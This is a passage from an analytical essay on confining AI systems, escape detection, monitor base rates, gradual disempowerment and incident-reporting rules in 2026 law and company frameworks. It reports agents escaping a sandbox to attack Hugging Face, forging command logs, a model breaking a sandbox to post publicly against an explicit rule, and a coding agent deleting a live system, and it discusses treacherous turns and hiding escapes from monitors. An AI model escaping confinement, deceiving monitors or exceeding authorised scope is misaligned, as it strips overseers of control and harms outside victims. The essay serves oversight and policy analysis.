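The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but a developer only needs to understand the one it is running. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

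A box can also be more cautious than the kind Alfonseca and colleagues consider. They call a system containable only if the box blocks it when it would do harm and lets it act whenever it wouldn't. A box could instead block everything it couldn't show to be safe. It would block many harmless actions too, making the system less useful, but their theorem doesn't rule out a box that stops every harmful action.

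More basically, the proof is about predicting harm, and a physical barrier can work without any prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues even assume that isolation works, so their proof can't show that it fails. The second step requires that running $T$ does no harm by itself, and they justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in their proof, has no contact with the outside world.

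They largely acknowledge these limits. They note that people run billions of programs, including every app on a phone, without a formal guarantee of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. In the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), they also accept that approximate methods might make a harm detector's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

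A detector that misjudges one plan in a million is very good against plans chosen at random, but less reassuring against an intelligent system that is looking for the plans the detector gets wrong. CSER's reply is also weak where it suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because today's agents routinely write and run their own code. CSER agrees that complex AI may be unpredictable in practice. Experience with software gives good reason to worry about that, with or without the theorem.

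### Systems short of superintelligence

Supporting the third premise requires showing that the systems capable of catastrophe are also the ones that could escape a box. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI smarter than humans to hide its plans, as Bostrom's system does. By the time its operators noticed an attempt to escape, it could already have code running elsewhere. It might have asked a rogue state for refuge in a data centre, or worked out how to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

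This argument is plausible for a system that is better than people at both planning and hacking. But in the dialogue that introduces Yudkowsky's AI-box games, even the character who rejects boxing says that it "might work" for an AI less intelligent than humans. Chalmers thought that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world was almost certainly impossible, but he recommended starting there anyway because the prospects were better with earlier systems. People could study those systems and then decide whether to give them limited communication and, later, access to the real world.

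The third premise leaves out the systems between today's models and superintelligence, including any that could help make a pathogen but couldn't get out of a good box. How many such systems there are, and how long they are in use, depends on how fast AI improves. In the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expected, an AI passes through this range so quickly that people get little experience with such systems. If progress through the range takes years, thousands of companies and individuals could use them before anyone builds a superintelligence.

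So far the slower version fits better, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were well short of superintelligence but already dangerous enough for confinement to matter. Sceptics of boxing can reply that these agents had escaped a sandbox, so confinement failed long before the AI was strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

That reply is a fair criticism of the boxes people actually build. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 2024 study that found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which let an attacker run code remotely, in 11 software frameworks for connecting language models to other programs. But developers make these frameworks for convenience, so their flaws are weak evidence about a box that engineers have designed mainly to hold a hostile system.

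A defender of the third premise can say that weaker systems will cause disasters but never the permanent loss of humanity's future. The argument then applies only to that permanent loss, not to the disasters killing ten million people that Sotala also considers.

### What an imperfect barrier is worth

Even if every box eventually fails, a box can still be worth having. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with tools, and banks buy them because the police may arrive in that time. Suppose a box has a 1% chance of failing each day, independently of other days. It will hold for 30 days with probability $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$, but for a year with a probability of less than 3%. This box would probably last through a month of testing, though it is too unreliable to use permanently.

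The delay helps only if people use it. Researchers could look for hidden dangers in the model, fix a weakness in the software it would have attacked, or decide not to release it. Bostrom's treacherous turn limits what they can learn, because a system that understands its situation will behave well for the month. Competitors may also use the time to catch up, which makes a cautious developer less willing to wait.

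A box also takes away some of the system's means of acting, and a more intelligent player can lose if its handicap is large enough. A participant in one online debate about boxing compared this with playing chess against Stockfish, a program far better than any human. Stockfish beats him every time without its queen, but he usually wins if it also plays without its rooks. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to boxing, since Stockfish can't get its rooks back during the game, while a boxed AI might well regain access to the internet.

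Defenders can combine several imperfect barriers, such as a sealed network and a rule that two people must approve every change. If each of three barriers fails 30% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail only 2.7% of the time. This calculation means little for a superintelligence, because a system clever enough to defeat one barrier can probably defeat the others. The failures should be closer to independent for weaker systems, whose abilities are uneven. A system that is excellent at finding software flaws may be bad at deceiving two suspicious engineers.

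The first two premises therefore show only that a useful box can fail. The conclusion requires that it would fail against nearly every system capable of a catastrophe, and too quickly for the delay to help. Yudkowsky may be right about this for a superintelligence, but the argument is much weaker for less capable systems.

### The charge that the argument removed the boxes

Some people in the AI safety community think the case against boxing did harm. They say that after Yudkowsky's arguments and games, researchers mostly stopped discussing confinement, and nobody pressed AI companies to practise it. OpenAI then connected models to the web with little organised opposition. These critics suggest that if safety researchers had demanded boxes, the first products with web access might have arrived a year or two later, or the companies might at least have had to explain how they limited what a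 model could do online.

Others in the same discussions dispute this history. One participant said people broadly agreed that a box wouldn't contain steadily improving AI for long, but there was no consensus against using boxes in the meantime, since they might provide months or even years of extra time. Yudkowsky and Soares point to commercial pressure, and note that smaller companies connect each new model to every tool they can find. They add that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, a more reckless competitor would control the future.

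The commercial explanation seems the better one for why companies connected their models at all. Customers want agents that can do things, and many firms that had never heard of the AI-box games built them. Commercial demand doesn't explain as well when companies connected their models or how carefully they did it. Outside pressure might have persuaded some of them to start with read-only web access or to keep better records. The critics may therefore be right about part of the delay, though nobody can test this.

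Any company can also conveniently use the remark about reckless competitors to justify connecting its own models, and the remark becomes true if all of them do.

### Catastrophe through permitted use

There is a second argument that little changes, and it doesn't depend on how well boxing works. In some accounts of catastrophe, people give AI systems more and more of the world's work and choose the positions the systems do it from, so these accounts have no escape step to remove.

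The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two such failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and a company might report profits without producing anything of value. As AI gets better at improving these numbers, people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they care about. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour gains them more influence. During a crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time, and by then people depend on them too much to recover.

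*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI seeking power in a coordinated way. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do: people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems have always needed human work and thought. Even brutal regimes depended on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

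The economy is their most detailed example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to provide those things. If AI takes over most of the work, wages no longer give people this influence. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to faster rivals, as Sotala also expected. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the replacement.

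The effects then spread to politics. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain comfortable, perhaps living on shares or a basic income, while losing nearly all influence over the economy. Or AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so many could no longer afford to live. Either could happen in an economy that appears to be growing rapidly.

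Labour's share of income long remained stable through many earlier waves of automation, which gives some reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI might do nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong, because voters who are losing their incomes might restrict AI while their votes still count, and companies with fewer paying customers might have less to invest in it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures on governments, markets and culture to reinforce one another and make such resistance difficult, but they describe this as a plausible danger and do not estimate its probability.

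*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many agents, without a single defining event. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen after companies release their models, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. A stronger sandbox would do little, because the systems have permission to do what they are doing.

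So if most of the danger comes from these gradual routes, removing the escape step has little effect on the total. Suppose that someone puts the risk from gradual routes at 6% and the risk from routes that need an escape at 2%, and that the two risks simply add. If the second doubles to 4% because no escape is necessary, the total goes from 8% to 10%, an increase of only a quarter. (These figures are illustrative.)

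This calculation assumes that ending confinement doesn't affect the gradual routes, which is doubtful. A company can follow the advice of an AI that only answers questions, but it can replace far more of its staff with agents that send emails, place orders and move money. Internet access therefore makes gradual disempowerment easier, even though nothing has to escape. If it raised that risk from 6% to 8%, the total would reach 12%, and half of the increase would come from systems doing the jobs people gave them.

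## What defenders lose and keep when there is no escape to detect

A box that eventually fails can still alert its owner to the failure. Arguments against boxing are mostly about whether the barrier holds, so they have little bearing on this benefit. Losing it matters most in accounts of harm through permitted use, where an alarm on the box would have nothing to detect.

### What an escape step gives besides a barrier

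An escape is a clear violation. No ordinary task in a sealed sandbox requires an outside connection, so a single one justifies an alarm. According to OpenAI (2026), the test that led to the July attack gave the agents no direct internet access. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. Attack code was normal in that test because writing it was the task, but anyone could have recognized a connection to the open internet as abnormal without studying the agents' reasoning.

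An escape can also happen some time before the harm. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and had got deep into Hugging Face's systems by the 13th, so a quick response to the first connection might have prevented most of the damage. In Anthropic's tests, the models had an open internet connection from the start, and the earliest unmistakable sign of trouble was an attack on a real company.

A barrier also provides evidence of intent. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle as the July agents and given up, so the obstacle revealed a difference between the models. The paper also describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly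 on GitHub. An hour's work to get around an explicit rule is hard to dismiss as a mistake, but the same post might well have looked like one if an open connection had let the model make it in a moment.

Finally, an escape gives outsiders a specific event to act on. After the Hugging Face attack became public, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. It is much harder to demand an explanation for a slow increase in harmful use that has no date and no obvious victim.

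### Whether a capable system would set off the alarm

One objection is that detecting escape attempts was never a dependable alarm. A system that understood its situation would wait until it expected to succeed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or would hide the attempt. The alarm would then catch only clumsy systems, and people might trust the others too much because they hadn't set it off.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a harmless model never tries to escape. If a misaligned model would make a visible attempt during testing 80% of the time, a test without an attempt lowers the estimate from 10% to

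$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If the model is good at waiting and would make a visible attempt just 5% of the time, the same quiet test lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%. The objection is right that a quiet test is almost no evidence about a patient system.

The 2026 incidents show a more ordinary weakness. IST points out that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, so an alarm could have gone unnoticed even if the agents did nothing to evade detection. In exercises IST ran in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI laboratory, monitoring and response had already lagged well behind what the models could do.

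But a system that can wait or hide before an escape can do the same while working with permission, when it has no conspicuous step to conceal. The objection therefore applies at least as strongly to the methods that replace the alarm. The alarm also works best against systems that are bad at planning and concealment. Many of these are weaker systems that containment would have stopped, and removing the need to escape increases the risk from them the most.

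### Ten harmful sessions among ten million

When a system has permission to act, defenders have to tell its harmful actions apart from ordinary ones. An agent that writes to strangers might be recruiting accomplices or selling insurance. One that scans a network for weaknesses might be planning an attack or working for the network's owner.

The difficulty comes from how rare the harmful cases are. Suppose that a service handles 10 million sessions, 10 of which are seriously harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. (These figures are an illustration, and a real detector might be much worse.) It will flag about 10 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged session is harmful is

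$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}990} \approx 0.001.$$

The detector classifies 99.9% of all sessions correctly, but only one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Catching the last 1% of harmful sessions would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless session in a million.

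An alarm on a sealed sandbox can have a very low false alarm rate, because harmless sessions almost never cross the boundary. Suppose there were ten escapes in 10 million sessions. If the alarm caught nearly all of them and went off by mistake once, about ten alarms in eleven would be real. The software can be simple because it checks a rule that ordinary work has no reason to break.

Developers can improve the odds that a flagged session is a real attack without such a rule. A second check on the flagged sessions, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, would leave about 10 false alarms alongside the 10 real ones. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since both checks may flag an engineer who is testing her own company's defences. Comparing all the sessions from one account would also help, where privacy guarantees allow it.

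More thorough monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's new system checks a model's output token by token, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing at roughly 20%. OpenAI requires the system for its most capable training runs, which are already very expensive, so the added cost is large. The extra spending doesn't remove the base-rate problem, which depends on how often the checks are wrong.

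The 14 practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* considered patterns in a system's output the most reliable signs of trouble. They recommended looking for an agent that does far more than its task requires, or one that applies the skill of a state hacking service to a trivial goal. The paper also describes an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which has collected hundreds of incidents from conversations users posted online. Because users have already picked these out as strange, there are fewer sessions to search, but the method misses anything users don't notice or don't want to publish.

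### California's law

Many rules for advanced AI take effect after a specific event, which for some is escape, theft of the weights or loss of control. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of very large models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

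The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or changing or exfiltrating them, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred, where the law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

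A developer that found its stolen weights on a stranger's server would not have to report this as exfiltration if nobody had been hurt. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this among the changes to the bill, which narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The change spares the state many minor reports, but defenders lose the warning time that makes detecting an escape useful.

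The fourth category is the only one that clearly allows for a report before anyone is hurt. It might apply to the July agents that forged records of their commands. OpenAI could reply that the behaviour came up in an evaluation, although that evaluation measured hacking, not deception. The state could also struggle to show that the forgeries materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If a hosted model harms people through its permitted internet access without deceiving its developer, the law requires no incident report until the harm amounts to a catastrophe or someone judges the incident a loss of control that injured a person.

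The exfiltration category rarely applies to published weights, since downloading them is authorised. Harm on a catastrophic scale would still count, but the developer may never learn that its model was involved. The law also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration has 27 billion weights. A model of that size would have to train on about 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers are known to use. The law encourages reports about models below the threshold but doesn't require them.

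SB 53 deals best with internal use because one of its requirements applies even without an incident. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries from the public, and they contain only what the developer has found, so they would be unlikely to reveal a coup by the company's leaders.

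### The European code of practice

The European Union's code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its reporting triggers are broader than California's. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured. If these terms applied to the July attack, OpenAI's five days would have started on 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face.

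The code defines self-exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor. Because access alone is enough, the definition would cover an agent that read the weights to start an unmonitored copy, even if the file never left the company. This makes the code better suited to internal rogue deployments than rules about stolen weights usually are. Its definition of insider threats covers senior management as well as models, though a company would still have to report on its own leaders.

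Once a developer publishes the weights, most of this no longer applies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires security measures only until the weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". It also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But open models are only months behind closed ones, so the duty to guard a particular closed model may not last long.

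Developers of published models still have to monitor what happens after release. The code suggests watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, among other methods. These can reveal a worm that is already spreading, but are unlikely to reveal a person quietly using a downloaded model to plan a biological attack.

The code separately lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, and defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A hosted model that does harm with its permissions intact doesn't necessarily meet this definition, because its developer can still shut it down. The cyberattack trigger would apply if the model hacked someone, and another trigger covers deaths. A slow campaign of manipulation might set off neither until someone could connect it to a serious harm.

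### The companies' own frameworks

The leading companies mostly use a different kind of trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets thresholds for what a model can do in areas such as hacking and improving AI. OpenAI promises not to deploy models above them "until we've built safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". These thresholds have an advantage when there is no escape to detect, because they apply before the model has done anything.

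Its weakness is that the same model can be much more dangerous with one set of permissions than with another. A related condition led to a dispute over OpenAI's framework in February 2026, when safety experts accused the company of failing to apply the required safeguards against misalignment to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for hacking. OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a model at that level could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said the model had not shown. As Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) points out, the July agents reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that hacking is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so a model that was dangerous through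 sabotage or persuasion would not trigger them.

OpenAI has started to rewrite the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, starts from nearly the same definition of loss of control as the European code, but extends it to evading a developer's or user's controls and to autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Under the criterion for autonomous conduct, a model could be out of control while running on OpenAI's own servers. That criterion would not cover legal but harmful conduct, such as giving biased advice.

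Anthropic's first policy also worked by thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. A risk report can cover dangers inside the company that never produce an incident, but a harmful plan could start and finish between two reports.

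The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds and considers models that might learn to undermine human control. Like the other two companies' documents, it governs only one developer's conduct. If a different company publishes a model of similar ability, none of these frameworks applies to the people who download it.

### Who could receive a shutdown order

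The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, would let the government order a dangerous model shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

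A model could cause several of the listed incidents without leaving its developer's data centre. It could interfere with a shutdown, hide an action from a monitor, or act in unintended ways that kill at least ten people or do $100 million of damage. It could also pursue a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, for instance by removing safety restrictions or accessing its own weights without permission.

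However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power, even though the sponsors cite that attack as a reason for the bill. Their other example, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), is the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. But strong abilities alone aren't a covered incident either.

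An order could reach a model only if training it took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also operate the model, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. This covers the main commercial models from the largest American developers. It could also cover a cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open model, but the order would stop only that company's copies, not a criminal's copy on his own hardware or a worm on hijacked machines.

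It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a company uses only internally. The company might qualify because of its other products, and its internal model might then count as part of the same covered technology. But the bill defines a covered company by the technology it offers to others, so a lawyer could argue that an unreleased model is not covered. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year and could use an update to settle the question. An order from the government would not help if the company's leaders were using the model to seize power together with that government.

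### Authorised scope as a test

If a system has permission to act outside a sandbox, defenders can usefully check whether it stayed within what its operator authorised, since a model can exceed its authorisation without leaving a sandbox. For example, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

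*Signals in the Noise* describes a case from ordinary work. In December 2025, an AWS coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. The paper counts this as a system working as designed, so an alarm for escape would not have gone off. A check on the agent's scope could have stopped it if someone had made clear that fixing the bug did not include deleting the system.

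People often leave such limits unstated, as the Institute did with the open internet. IST notes that Anthropic's prompt set no boundaries on access either. It wants developers to publish such prompts so that outsiders can tell whether a model broke a rule or was never given one. Operators can avoid part of the problem by requiring approval for any action that is hard to reverse, though people may start approving requests automatically if they get too many.

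Small violations of scope are also much more common than escapes. If 1% of harmless sessions included a minor violation, a service with 10 million such sessions would have 100,000 violations to sort through. IST's ranking of incidents by severity helps with this sorting. IST puts the three sets of incidents from 2026 at its second level, which requires that the behaviour has moved from a test environment to real systems and that several pieces of evidence point to the same kind of problem. The problem in these cases was agents acquiring resources without authorisation.

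The test fits a hosted agent best, because the developer and the customer can both set limits and check the records. Inside a company, it would catch an agent that starts an unauthorised copy of itself, but it could miss Hubinger's saboteur, which biases experiments it was asked to run. For a downloaded model, the person running it decides what is authorised, so a criminal's agent can attack a hospital without exceeding its scope.

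### Defences that remain

Several defences don't require an escape, and the table sets out how far each one reaches.

| Defence | Hosted model with internet access | Downloaded model | Model used inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts | Stops a user or agent until it opens another account | Leaves the copy running, but can cut off its email, payments or rented machines | Removes the permissions of an employee or agent |
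| Stopping the model | The developer can stop every copy it hosts | Works only at hosting companies that cooperate | The company can stop it, if its leaders want to |
| Checks by compute providers | Useful if an agent's harness runs elsewhere and sends in requests | Can reveal rented processors, but not private or hijacked ones | Little use if the company owns the machines |
| Hardening targets | Works | Works | Works for outside victims, and for the company's own weights and monitors |
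| Screening biological orders | Works | Works | Works |

*Signals in the Noise* gives compute providers more attention than other defences. The paper argues that stolen weights are becoming less of a concern than what an agent does with access to someone else's model. A highly capable agent has to send each step of its reasoning to a server that can run such a model, and a few cloud companies own most of these servers. The paper calls this the most reliable place to look for a system that is out of control. However, the companies that can see the traffic aren't the ones currently looking for AI risks, so they would need to arrange to share data with those who are. This approach also becomes less useful as smaller models improve, since a worm like Guan and colleagues' needs no cloud provider.

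Defences at the target work against every kind of model because they don't depend on knowing where an attack comes from. Once a flaw is repaired, neither an escaped system nor a customer's agent can exploit it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, but IST warns that Hugging Face was an unusual victim and that a similar attack on a less well-defended organisation could have done more damage.

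Screening works similarly in biology. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory would have to get past this screening whether or not it had ever been confined. Screening can still fail if a supplier doesn't do it, if the sequence is unlike anything on the list, or if the attacker owns a machine that makes DNA. It also covers only one route to catastrophe, since sabotaged research, a coup and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines don't require an order that a supplier could refuse.
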